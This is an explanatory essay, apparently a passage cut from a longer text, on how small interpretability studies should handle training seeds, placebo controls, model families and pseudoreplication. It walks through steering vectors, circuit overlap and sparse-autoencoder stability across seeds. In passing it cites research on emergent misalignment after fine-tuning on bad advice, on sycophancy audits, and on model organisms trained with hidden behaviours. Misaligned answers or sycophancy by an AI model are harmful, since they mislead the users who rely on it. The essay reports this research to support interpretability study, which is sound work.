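# Seeds, placebo controls and model families on a small compute budget: what small interpretability studies can establish

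## What a small interpretability study does, and what can be repeated in it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers design the training process, but the process itself sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical test for understanding a network: whether knowledge of its internal mechanisms lets a person predict its behaviour or reach some other goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

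Many interpretability studies are small. One person with a few GPUs can download an open model with a billion weights and study it for weeks. But that person doesn't have enough compute to repeat everything, and has to choose among retraining the model with new random seeds, running placebo controls that should show no effect, and trying the method on other models.

### One study from start to finish

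A model organism is a model trained on purpose to have a known unusual behaviour, so that researchers can test methods for finding hidden behaviour. Researchers can make one by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it a little further on a small new dataset. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's gemma-3-1b-it and with OLMo2-1B, a model of about one billion weights whose developers also published its training data. They trained in three behaviours: recommending Italian dishes whenever food comes up, holding false beliefs about baking cakes, and fixating on submarines.

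Next the researcher examines the model's internals. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so a researcher can add to that total too. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to shift the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

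*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the most common recipes. In contrastive activation addition the researcher writes N pairs of texts, here the same question about dinner with an Italian answer and with some other answer. The model reads both, and the researcher records the activations h at one layer and at the last token, then averages the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(Italian answer) − h(other answer)]

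While the model writes, the program adds αv to its activations at every token, where α sets the strength. Szablewski and colleagues used a different contrast, the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's over 10,000 prompts with their responses.

Finally, to measure the vector's effect, the researcher picks 200 prompts unrelated to food, has the model answer each one with and without the vector, and counts the answers that mention Italian cooking. A second language model often does the counting. If the count rises from 4 without the vector to 16 with it, the result is an increase of 6 percentage points, from 2% to 8%.

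Other methods would have answered other questions about the same model:

- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property off the activations, for instance whether a prompt concerns food. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, caution, a successful probe shows that the information is there and not that the model uses it.
- Ablation switches a component off, or replaces its output with an average, to see what changes.
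- A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, said to carry out a behaviour. The usual check is whether the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is off.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, typically 16 to 128 times as wide as the activations themselves. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

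### Where chance enters

If the researcher had repeated the whole study, the answer would not have been exactly 6. The table lists the study's steps in order and marks each point where something could have turned out differently.

| Point in the study | What chance settles | What redraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of OLMo2-1B | Initial weights, order of the data | A new pretraining run, normally out of reach |
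| Assembling the fine-tuning set | Which examples get in | A new training sample |
| Fine-tuning | Initial weights of any added parts, order of the examples, dropout (random switching-off of units during training) | A training seed |
| Extracting the vector | Which texts supply the activations | A data draw |
| Fitting a probe or SAE, if there is one | Its initial weights and the order of its data | A method seed |
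| Choosing the test | Which 200 prompts | A data draw |
| Writing the answers | Each next token, if the program samples | Sampling again from the same model |
| Running on a GPU | Rounding | No seed at all |

In the fine-tuning row, what a new seed changes depends on the method. If the researcher updates all the weights of a released model, every run starts from the same weights, and a new seed changes little besides the order of the examples. LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which start from random values. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that in one LoRA fine-tune, with the training examples held fixed, the seed controlled the initial LoRA weights, the data order, dropout and the state of the random-number generator. With either method, the seed doesn't affect the original pretraining,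 so the study includes only one pretraining run however many times the researcher fine-tunes the model.

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so its effect depends on the program. A new training seed produces a newly trained or fine-tuned model. A method seed changes only the interpretability procedure, such as a probe's initial weights. A data draw changes the prompts used to compute the result. The steering vector above has no method seed because it is an average of differences, which is the same every time apart from rounding. Running the extraction script with five seeds on the same texts and model therefore gives the same result five times.

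Authors call all three of these "seeds". In Krishnamachari's tutorial for engineers, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a new seed redraws the workload and noise of a simulation, which is close to a data draw. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), "train seed" means the initial weights and "data seed" means the order of the training data. Both would count as training seeds here. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits on 100 resampled sets of prompts. They correctly call this resampling, but a careless writer could report it as "100 seeds" even though it added no new models.

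Changing the seed sometimes varies less of an experiment than one would expect. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that take images and text, reports the spread of its results over three seeds, but notes in an appendix that the seed did not affect how the data was shuffled, so all three runs saw their examples in the same order.

A training seed can change a model's initial weights, the order of its training data, or both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* compares these options for a model of 300 million weights, with five training runs for each. The final loss (the model's error in predicting text held out from training) had a standard deviation (a measure of spread, explained below) of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two contributions were independent, they would have combined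 to about 0.0105, so either change alone seems to produce most of the variation, though five runs give only a rough estimate of spread. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) finds that data order and initial weights have about equal influence on how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, and that neither affects behavior on familiar ones. These results are mildly reassuring for anyone who fine-tunes all the weights and can only reshuffle the data, but fine-tuning starts from a model that is already trained, and the balance may differ there.

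### The GPU as a source of chance

The last row of the table surprises people who have fixed every seed. A computer rounds the numbers it stores, so the order in which it adds them can alter the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1.0 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Starting from 1.0 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1.0, because each sum rounds back down.

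A GPU does many such additions in parallel, in an order that can vary. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that when software processes several prompts together, the size of the batch changes how the GPU splits up its sums, so the same prompt can get slightly different numbers in batches of different sizes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar effect to the GPU model, since software picks different multiplication routines for different chips.

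These differences are tiny, but they can change the output when two candidate tokens nearly tie. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, two runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and involves no random choice. The model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in the other, and the two texts diverged from there.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of a seven-billion-weight model that writes out long chains of reasoning had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems. For two models that give shorter answers, it was 0.8 to 0.9 points on a 500-question test. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the variation nearly disappeared. The steering study also uses short answers, so it seems closer to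 those two models, but none of the models Yuan and colleagues tested was steered, and a steering vector might create more near-ties.

An easy precaution is to generate the steered and unsteered answers on the same type and number of GPUs with the same batch size, and to compute in FP32 where memory allows. Cooper and colleagues went further and fixed the order of addition, which made the outputs of the model's linear layers bit-for-bit identical on three generations of NVIDIA chips. Rounding also occurs during fine-tuning, where it may act like an unintended change of seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites earlier findings that a small instability is enough to cause most of the variance in a model's final loss.

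### Six statistical terms and one small example

Suppose the researcher fine-tunes the model with five different training seeds and extracts a new vector each time, using the same texts and 200 prompts. The changes are 0, 4, 6, 8 and 12 percentage points. A study with one seed could have reported any of these, from no effect to twice the average.

The **mean** is the sum divided by the number of results, here 6 points.

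The **standard deviation** measures how far single results typically lie from the mean. The squares of the five distances are 36, 4, 0, 4 and 36, which add up to 80. Dividing by four, one less than the number of results, gives 20. The standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5 points.

The **standard error** measures how much the mean would typically vary if someone repeated the five-seed exercise. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results, so 4.5/√5, or about 2 points. Running more seeds shrinks the standard error, but it only improves the estimate of the standard deviation.

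A 95% **confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. For five results from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the interval is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, which here gives 0.4 to 11.6 points. With very many seeds the multiplier would fall to 1.96. It is larger here because five results give an imprecise estimate of the spread.

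The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the vector had no effect on average. In the example it is 0.04, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. Krishnamachari warns that a large p-value is not evidence that there is no effect.

**Statistical power** is the probability that a study will pass the threshold when the effect is real. If the true mean were 6 points and the true standard deviation 4.5, a five-seed study like this one would pass about 62% of the time and miss the effect the other 38%.

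An interval reflects only the sources of variation used to compute it. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, with one training seed, a model fine-tuned on 2,348 examples had a lower error than one fine-tuned on 2,000, and the interval for the difference, −0.020 to −0.001, excluded zero. That interval accounted only for variation among test items. With three new training seeds, the average error was almost the same at both sizes.

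### Three ways to spend more compute

Whatever compute remains after the first result can go to more seeds, placebo controls or more model families. More training seeds test whether the 6 points came from one lucky fine-tuning run. Placebo controls repeat the procedure without the ingredient said to cause the effect, to test whether it would have given 6 points anyway. That concern is serious in this field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods gave plausible findings on networks with random weights. A model family is a group of models that share a developer's architecture, data and training recipe, and repeating the study on another family tests whether the result holds beyond OLMo.

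None of these checks can replace another. An effect may be similar across five seeds even though a random vector of equal length would also have produced it, and a flawless placebo control on one model doesn't show whether another fine-tuning run would produce the effect. Larger projects also have to limit what they repeat. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 model organisms and trained all three habits on a second family, Gemma, but they repeated the training under new data orders only for the cake-baking habit, because they lacked the resources to do it for the other two.

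## Matching the claim to the thing repeated

A researcher who can repeat only part of a study should first write its claim as one sentence, because the sentence settles which part to repeat. The unit of replication is whatever the researcher must draw afresh for a repetition to count as new evidence for that sentence. It changes as the claim about the Italian steering vector widens:

| Claim | Unit of replication |
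|---|---|
| Adding this vector to this fine-tuned model makes it mention Italian cooking more often on prompts unrelated to food | The prompt |
| This procedure finds such a vector in this model | A run of the procedure, with a new method seed or, if it has no random step, new texts |
| Fine-tuning OLMo2-1B on this data produces a model with such a vector | The fine-tuned model, from a new training seed |
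| Language models fine-tuned this way have such a vector | The model family |

### From one model to models in general

A claim about one released model on one kind of prompt needs enough prompts of that kind but no training seeds, since a retrained model would be a different model from the one in the claim. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, tells apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. They looked at attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In phrases such as "marinated lamb", one head in layer 3 directed on average 76% of its attention from the noun to the word before it, and ablating the candidate heads made the model worse at the task. The heads were much less reliable when "kind of" separated the two words or when a verb settled the meaning, so the claim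 has to name the sentence pattern.

Averages over mixed prompts can hide such limits. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE feature that looked important on a standard set of sentences about two named people but was active only when the names came in one of two orders. It also reports steering vectors whose average effect rose smoothly while a sizeable share of prompts moved the wrong way. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat an ablation as evidence about its average effect over a set of prompts, and consider claims about what would have happened on a single prompt largely unverifiable.

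Testing a claim about a method requires rerunning the method with new seeds. Suppose someone trains an SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations and reports a feature for Italian food. Retraining the SAE on the same activations shows whether the method finds that feature regularly or found it only once. The steering vector has no method seed, so the equivalent check is to extract it again from new texts. Both checks use the same model, so neither supports the claim that the method works on language models in general.

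A researcher needs newly trained models to support a claim about a training recipe. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish conclusions about an artifact (one particular trained model) from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. Much published work on the language model BERT rested on a single released copy, so they trained 25 new ones with different initial weights and data orders. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, so small studies usually rely on retrained models that others have released.

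A recipe claim also has to state what should recur. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, looking for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their positions varied. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Retraining with a different seed can therefore be expected to reproduce their early formation, but not necessarily their formation in layer 3.

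Claims about language models in general need to be tested on new model families. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) give a close parallel in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*. Comparing one outbred strain of mice with one inbred strain can't show whether outbred mice are smarter, however many mice are tested, because any two strains may differ in intelligence for unrelated reasons. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, would call this a problem of external validity, which is whether an effect carries over to the recipe of interest. More seeds of one recipe help only with statistical validity, which is whether the estimate is reliable given the sample.

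It is easy to claim more than the repetitions support. Rivière and Trott found that the layer containing Pythia-14M's word-sense heads varied across seeds. If they had studied only the main release, they might have written that the Pythia recipe puts these heads in layer 3. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out this variation in arguing that most circuit analysis still studies a single model.

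Titles often claim more than the study shows. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why fine-tuning on narrow bad advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Removing a few directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. This is good evidence about fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but the title makes a claim about emergent misalignment in general. The abstract does state that all measurements come from one model. A checklist in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) would catch this mismatch. It exempts existence proofs, which show only that at least one model behaved a certain way at one time, and counts anything more as a general claim, even attributing a trait to a model.

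### Many measurements of few models

Pseudoreplication means counting measurements that depend on one another as if they were independent. Lazic and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tests whether male mice have heavier brains than females by weighing the brains of one male and one female five times each. That gives ten numbers but only one animal of each sex. They also found the error in 46% of 200 animal studies that treated parents and measured the offspring. Only 22% had clearly replicated the right thing, and the rest gave too little information to judge. Krishnamachari warns engineers about the same mistake, using the example of a million data packets from one simulation run, and notes that the resulting intervals can be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

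The interpretability version is to test three models on 200 prompts each and report 600 observations for a claim about models in general. How much this exaggerates the evidence depends on r, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between models:

r = between-model variance / (between-model variance + within-model variance)

If a single measurement has variance σ², then rσ² of it lies between models and (1 − r)σ² within them. Averaging m prompts on one model shrinks only the within-model part, so the average has variance

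rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the measurements were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of measurements by the design effect gives the number of independent measurements that would have the same variance. For three models, 200 prompts each and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 600 measurements are equivalent to about 29 independent ones.

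| Prompts per model (3 models, r = 0.1) | Measurements | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 15.8 |
| 50 | 150 | 25.4 |
| 200 | 600 | 28.7 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 29.7 |

Adding prompts cannot raise the figure above 30, the number of models divided by r, because more prompts don't average out the differences between models. Six models with 100 prompts each also give 600 measurements, but those are equivalent to 55 independent ones.

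Even 29 is optimistic, because it describes the precision of the average when r is known, and three models give a very poor estimate of r. An interval computed from three model averages uses a multiplier of 4.30 standard errors, compared with about 2.05 for 29 independent observations.

Published values of r vary widely. *AMEL* (2026), which measures how earlier messages bias a model's judgments, reports 0.026 for 12 models from five providers. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.361 for one outcome across six models, and cautions that six models give an imprecise estimate of the between-model variance. Unlimited prompts on one model would be worth about 38 independent measurements at the first value and about 3 at the second. Neither figure transfers directly to a steering study, which measures how much adding the vector changes the response to each prompt. Models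 could differ widely in how often they mention Italian food and still respond similarly to the vector, or the reverse.

All this applies when the claim is about models in general. If the claim is only about those three models, the prompts are the right unit to count, and 600 different prompts give a sample size of 600. The differences between the models are then part of what the study describes.

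However, the prompts may repeat. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits Gemini models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, using the same 350 prompts on eight model variants. Its 8,830 responses have a correlation of 0.171 within a prompt, so they are worth about 1,716 independent responses. The paper acknowledges that its confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow, though its main effects hold in an analysis by prompt. Asking one model the same thing repeatedly can add even less independent information. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

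Nadaf avoids this mistake by treating the prompt as the unit of analysis. The 27.7% rate comes from 2,100 answers to 83 prompts. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from 25.8% to 29.6%. Nadaf's interval runs from 21.3% to 34.6%, about three and a half times as wide.

### When one model is enough

One could object that a widely used model deserves study for its own sake. If millions of people talk to a model, a reliable account of what makes it refuse a request is worth having, even if another training run would have produced a different mechanism. Trott considers a version of this objection and accepts that generalisation is no concern for anyone who only wants to describe individual models. But the field mostly wants findings that apply beyond individual models. Trott quotes Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if circuits mostly failed to recur across models,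 researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year."

The objection seems right, but it applies to few small studies. Hardly anyone uses Pythia-14M, and researchers study it because it takes little compute and they hope it resembles models that matter, which is a claim about other models. A single model is also enough for an existence proof or for refuting a universal claim. One well-tested exception would disprove, for example, the claim that every language model stores a fact in a certain way.

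### Averaging first, and when to do more

Data are nested when measurements are grouped within larger units, as prompts are within seeds. Krishnamachari's default is to reduce each independent run to one number and compute the statistics from those numbers. The five changes in the earlier example, which averaged 6 points with an interval of 0.4 to 11.6, are already one number per run.

Suppose the researcher had pooled the prompts instead. If the vector never removed a mention of Italian cooking, it added one in 60 of the 1,000 pairs of answers, and treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of 4.5 to 7.5 points. The correlation within a seed is only about 0.03, but with 200 prompts per seed it produces a design effect of about 7, which raises the standard error from 0.75 to 2 points.

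Pooling can also change a conclusion. Parsons, Teare and Sitch (2018), in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, reanalysed lymph node sizes from 12 cancer patients, six of whom had received radiotherapy, with six measurements per patient. Treating all 72 measurements as independent gave a p-value of 0.015, while averaging within each patient first gave 0.322.

A mixed-effects model keeps every measurement and estimates the sources of variation separately. For seed i and prompt j, a simple one is

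change = μ + sᵢ + pⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the average effect, sᵢ is the deviation of that seed, pⱼ is the deviation of that prompt and eᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The seeds and prompts in the study count as random draws from larger populations. When every unit has the same number of measurements and the only question is the average effect, this extra work may change nothing: on the lymph node data, Parsons and colleagues got 0.322 again.

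A mixed-effects model helps when the data are uneven, for instance because some answers are unusable. After Parsons and colleagues deleted half the measurements at random, the mixed-effects estimate of the difference between groups was 0.263 mm, close to the original 0.283 mm, while simple averaging gave 0.199 mm.

The model above also helps when a claim covers both new seeds and new prompts, because it includes both sources of variation. Averaging within seeds leaves out variation from the choice of prompts, because all five seeds answered the same 200 prompts. Sellam and colleagues avoid the need for such a model by resampling the seeds and test examples with replacement, recomputing the average, and repeating this many times to see how much it varies. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, add that giving each test sentence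 its own term separates differences in difficulty from the noise, and that mixed-effects models can be used to test whether an effect depends on some property of the text, such as its readability.

If the researcher analyses the raw answers instead of the changes, the statistical model can include a "random intercept", which lets each trained model have its own base rate of Italian answers, and a "random slope", which lets the vector's effect differ between models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends considering slopes when the condition varies within a unit, as it does here. Without random slopes, the analysis assumes the effect is identical in every model, and thousands of prompts can again produce a misleadingly small standard error. The sensitivity analysis in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* treats its six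 models as a sample from a wider population but gives them only random intercepts, so its interval for the main effect doesn't allow that effect to vary from model to model.

A mixed-effects model can't make inference reliable when there are very few top-level units. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compares three languages and notes that its standard mixed-model p-values overstate confidence, so it also reports a bootstrap that resamples whole language groups. Three groups allow only ten distinct resamples, so that check is rough too. A study with three seeds has the same problem, and reporting the average for each seed is better than relying on a mixed-effects model's estimate of how much seeds vary.

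## How much interpretability results change from seed to seed

A study with three or five seeds gives a poor estimate of how much its results vary, so its planners have to rely on estimates from larger studies. Some of those studies resampled the prompts, some reran the interpretability method with new random choices, and some compared models trained from different seeds. Together they suggest that a model's behavior and rough mechanism repeat more often than the particular heads, connections or features that a method picks out. Most of this difference is real, but part of it comes from how researchers number and count the parts of a network.

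### New prompts for the same model

A circuit search returns a set of edges, the connections along which one component of the network reads another's output. To compare two circuits, researchers often compute the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two searches return ten edges each, and seven edges appear in both. There are 13 different edges in all, so the overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. The score ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits.

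Méloux and colleagues used this measure on their 100 bootstrap resamples, each drawn from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model on three tasks. In one of them, indirect object identification, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across all models and tasks, the average overlap between circuits from different resamples was 0.561, close to the example above. Overlap was higher in GPT-2 small than in the two larger models.

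A search can amplify small differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effect of a single edge in GPT-2 small exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was about half its mean. With a faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two were equal, averaging over 100 prompts would still give the edge's effect to within about 10%, which is accurate enough for reporting the effect itself. But the search keeps or drops each edge depending on whether its average passes a cutoff, so an edge near the cutoff may be kept with one set of prompts and dropped with another.

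Circuits from newly generated datasets had an average overlap of 0.790. For paraphrased prompts the average was 0.799, though the paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks. It is puzzling that both figures are so much higher than the bootstrap figure of 0.561, because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, because a new dataset also introduces sampling noise.

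They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. For two circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 89% of their edges. This threshold is harder to meet for small circuits, such as those for indirect object identification in the instruction-tuned Llama model, which had between 3 and 12 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the threshold, while two 30-edge circuits that share 29 have an overlap of 0.94. Researchers should therefore report the circuit's size and how often each edge appeared, as well as the overlap.

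Low overlap between circuits found on different prompts is also weak evidence about the model if the circuits don't reproduce its behaviour. On average, the circuits from bootstrap resamples disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts.

### Different edges, same computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits by what they do as well as by their edges in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their main task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. Four conditions used tokens from different bands of frequency in the training data, and a fifth, mixed condition served as a control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits.

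The circuits differed between bands, and even between repeated searches within a band. But edges found only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In every model with more than 70 million weights, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that a search picks one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones.

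Their tests could have been too insensitive to detect a real difference, so they also trained small transformers to switch between two rules that relied on different components. In these transformers, the same tests detected both different edges and different functions. The tests could still have missed small effects, because they had 80% power only for accuracy differences of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

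This weakens one reading of the 0.561 figure, since two circuits can share few edges and still describe the same computation. It also means a researcher who presents one search's edges as "the circuit" claims too much. Anyone repeating the functional test should keep only the edges the search selected. It is common to keep every outgoing connection of a selected component instead, and Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

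Repeated searches can also make the result more stable. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) deleted examples at random, ran the search on each of 1,000 reduced datasets, and kept only components that appeared in nearly all the resulting circuits. A formula gives the number of dataset changes that are guaranteed not to alter the circuit. With the default settings for images, which delete each example with probability 0.6 and require 95% agreement, the guarantee covers one change. Larger datasets allow a higher deletion probability and a stronger guarantee.

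Voting can discard useful edges. If two edges can do the same job and each appears in half the searches, neither gets enough votes. Even so, in the three language tasks that Anani and colleagues tried on GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were as accurate as the ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer edges. Searching 1,000 reduced datasets took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search, because the program can reuse most of its calculations. Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits agree across random seeds, but these appear to be method seeds, not training seeds.

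### New seeds for a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's features come in no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs requires first pairing up their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used an algorithm that finds the best overall pairing. They counted a feature as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The match had to hold in both the encoder, which detects the feature, and the decoder, which writes it back into the activations.

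Two SAEs trained with different seeds on activations from Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. The shared fraction was smaller for SAEs with more features and larger after longer training. Some of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a single run misses some interpretable features.

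Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found that a feature from one SAE reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Roughly 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

These results look much more reassuring than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the two studies used different models, read the activations at different places, and trained dictionaries of different sizes (about 16,000 here). Gerasimov and colleagues also required a match only in the decoder. None of these percentages can be assumed to hold for a new SAE. In both studies, the SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights, so a method seed that also reshuffles the data might produce more variation.

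Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of either stable or unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and to the language model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. Automatic descriptions of them used the word "substring" 39% of the time, against 11% for stable features.

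However, unstable features aren't simply noise. One person can describe a position on a map by its distance north and east, and another by its distance north-east and north-west. Their directions differ, but both pairs cover the same map. Something similar seems to happen in SAEs. Individual unstable features changed with the seed, but the main directions they spanned in one SAE accounted well for the unstable features of another. In an artificial dataset where Gerasimov and colleagues knew the true features, those confined to a two-dimensional plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the rest reappeared almost always. They caution that this demonstrates one cause of instability, which may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

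Stability also depends on the type of SAE. The main experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. At a similar sparsity, an older type that penalises total activation had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

For a researcher who has found one feature for Italian food, how often that feature reappears matters more than any of these averages. Retraining even a few SAEs is informative, because a feature that appears in half of all runs will appear in all three of three new SAEs only one time in eight.

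### New training runs

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released the largest collection of small language models relevant to a claim about a training recipe. They trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original models, that makes ten seeds per size and 50 runs in total. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order.

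Accuracy on standard tests was consistent among models of the same size, and so were the results of probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech. Only two of the 50 runs stood out. Both were models with 410 million weights, and in both the loss jumped abruptly during training. Three seeds picked at random from the ten at that size would include at least one of these two runs just over half the time.

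Models trained from different seeds can have similar accuracy but answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. On questions with four options, where two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they choose the same option about 62% of the time. Something similar is likely in steering studies, where two training seeds could produce vectors that have the same average effect but work on different prompts.

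Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different seeds. The training data mixed simple stories with a memory task, in which a secret code appears in the text and a later question requires the model to recall it. All six models learned the task. Xu then selected the attention heads whose output at the question varied much more across prompts as the model learned. In one model, these were four heads in layer 0, the first of eight layers. Ablating them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four other heads in that layer had almost no effect. In the other five models, the selected heads were in layers 5 to 7.

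The six lists have an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.04, but this is weak evidence that the seeds produced different solutions, because the number of a head within its layer is an arbitrary label. Swapping heads 3 and 6, together with their connections, would not change what the model computes. Even if two separately initialised models solve the task identically, there is therefore no reason to expect the same job to be in the same numbered head. Comparing each of the five models with late-layer heads with every other gives five shared heads in total, about as many as picking the same numbers of heads at random from those three layers would give. The difference in layers is better evidence that the models work differently, because the order of the layers affects the computation.

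Even that difference may be smaller than the lists suggest. In a second model, ablating the selected heads, which were in layers 6 and 7, reduced accuracy from 53% to 27%. Ablating the four layer 0 heads that carried the numbers in the first model reduced the second model's accuracy to 25%, although a figure caption in the paper says that another seed's heads have no effect. Xu concludes that both models use those four heads. However, Xu compared the result with random heads from layers 6 and 7 but not from layer 0, so the second model may need layer 0 more generally. In either case, the selection method missed the second model's dependence on layer 0.

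Counting heads avoids the labelling problem. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five models built like GPT-2 small that differ only in training seed. For indirect object identification, they ran each model on two prompts with different answers and copied the outputs of chosen heads from the first run into the second. If those heads carry the answer, the model should switch to the first prompt's answer. They then looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch more than 90% of the time.

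In each of the five models, exactly one pair among the 144 heads was enough. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture but comes from a different training run and recipe, needed three heads. All six models had accuracies between 98.9% and 99.8%, so accuracy alone did not reveal the difference.

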